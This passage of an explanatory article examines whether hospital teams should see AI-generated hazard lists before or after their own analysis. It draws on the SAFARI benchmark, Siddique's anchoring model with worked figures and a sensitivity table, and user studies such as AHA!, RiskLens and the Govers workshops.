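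Newer models have a similar weakness. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often wrote plausible descriptions but left out circumstances that determined how dangerous a hazard was. They also misjudged whether a driver could still prevent the accident. When assigning the standard risk levels, the best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 on macro-F1, which weights every level equally.

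On a neonatal ward, the nurse who notices that a baby looks grey has the driver's role. A model can't estimate how likely she is to notice without information on how many babies she looks after. Staff could supply that number, but they would first have to realise that it mattered.

### How a list can narrow the search

The main argument against showing suggestions is anchoring, the tendency of a first idea or figure to pull later judgements towards it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes how this could happen in hazard analysis. An AI's list shapes analysts' idea of which kinds of hazard count. Checking the list has a clear end, so they do that instead of searching for missing hazards. They may also doubt a hazard they found themselves if the AI hasn't mentioned it, and managers who see a list appear in minutes may allow less time for the analysis.

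The evidence for each step comes mostly from other tasks. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, who did 19 percentage points worse with AI on work beyond its abilities. In the fault-tree experiments, even experienced mechanics failed to allow fully for missing branches, and an AI's list of risks is also likely to be incomplete.

People who have used these tools describe similar effects. In the workshops by Govers and colleagues, one participant said that team members under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". Another wondered whether they would have had different ideas without it. Responsible AI professionals who tried AHA! feared that people would review its output instead of thinking for themselves. With 12 stakeholders, 16 behaviours and six endings for each combination (three from crowd workers and three from the model), a ward would have 1,152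 endings to read.

But the same professionals also found harms they believed they would have missed. One said they had forgotten the stress on content moderators and "should have thought about them". Some thought teams with no training needed a list to get started. Others wanted teams to think for themselves first, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the tool mainly as a second check.

### Should experts go first?

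Siddique uses a simple model to compare the two orders. Suppose the sepsis alarm has 100 hazards, of which experts alone would find 85 and an AI alone would find 65. If the experts read the AI's list first, they keep its 65 and look for the other 35. They would normally find 85% of those, but Siddique multiplies this share by four fractions:

- 0.8, because the list narrows the kinds of hazard they consider;
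- 0.3, because they spend 70% of their effort on checking the list;
- 0.7, because they drop some of their own ideas that the AI did not have;
- 0.6, because managers cut the time available by 40%.

The experts then find about 9% of the remaining 35 hazards, or three, for a total of 68. If the experts search first, they find 85. The AI then adds about five of the remaining 15, for a total of 90, because the experts' list limits its search and the experts reject some of its ideas.

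Siddique acknowledges that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in hazard analysis, but expects the conclusions to hold across a wide range. However, two changes are enough to reverse the ranking.

| Assumptions | Found if the AI's list comes first | Found if the experts go first |
|---|---|---|
| Siddique's values | 68 | 90 |
| The experts' first search also loses 40% of its time | 68 | 67 |
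| Experts alone would find 35 hazards instead of 85 | 66 | 56 |

The second row matters because Siddique says that time pressure also affects experts who go first, but leaves that effect out of the formula. The third row is closer to the anticoagulation clinic, where each group named only about a third of the estimated hazards. Going first therefore helps only if experts have enough time and knowledge to produce a good list. A tired group with only half an hour might do better to start from the AI's suggestions.

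The studies of real users don't settle the matter, because in most of them people did their own thinking before they saw any suggestions. The AHA! interviewees brainstormed before they saw the harms it suggested. The RiskLens participants drafted a plan for assessing risks, explored the incidents and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plan better on all 11 measures, but the study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans. In radiotherapy, the experts did their analyses years before the models made suggestions. All three studies suggest that people can still gain from suggestions after doing their own thinking, but none had a group that saw the suggestions first. In the Govers workshops, teams could choose when to ask for help, and one participant recalled that nobody in the team wanted to turn to the AI before they had some ideas of their own.

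Experts and the AI could also list risks separately, and someone could then merge the lists. This keeps either list from influencing the other, but whoever merges them has to remove the duplicates, which made up a third of the suggestions in the radiotherapy study.

Whichever method it uses, a hospital could save the nurses' own list of risks before anyone opens the AI's. If a nurse wrote that parents can't get anyone to listen, then crossed it out after seeing nothing similar in the AI's list, the facilitator would still have the original and could ask her why. The tool in the Govers workshops marked AI-written notes with a symbol so people could see where each idea came from.
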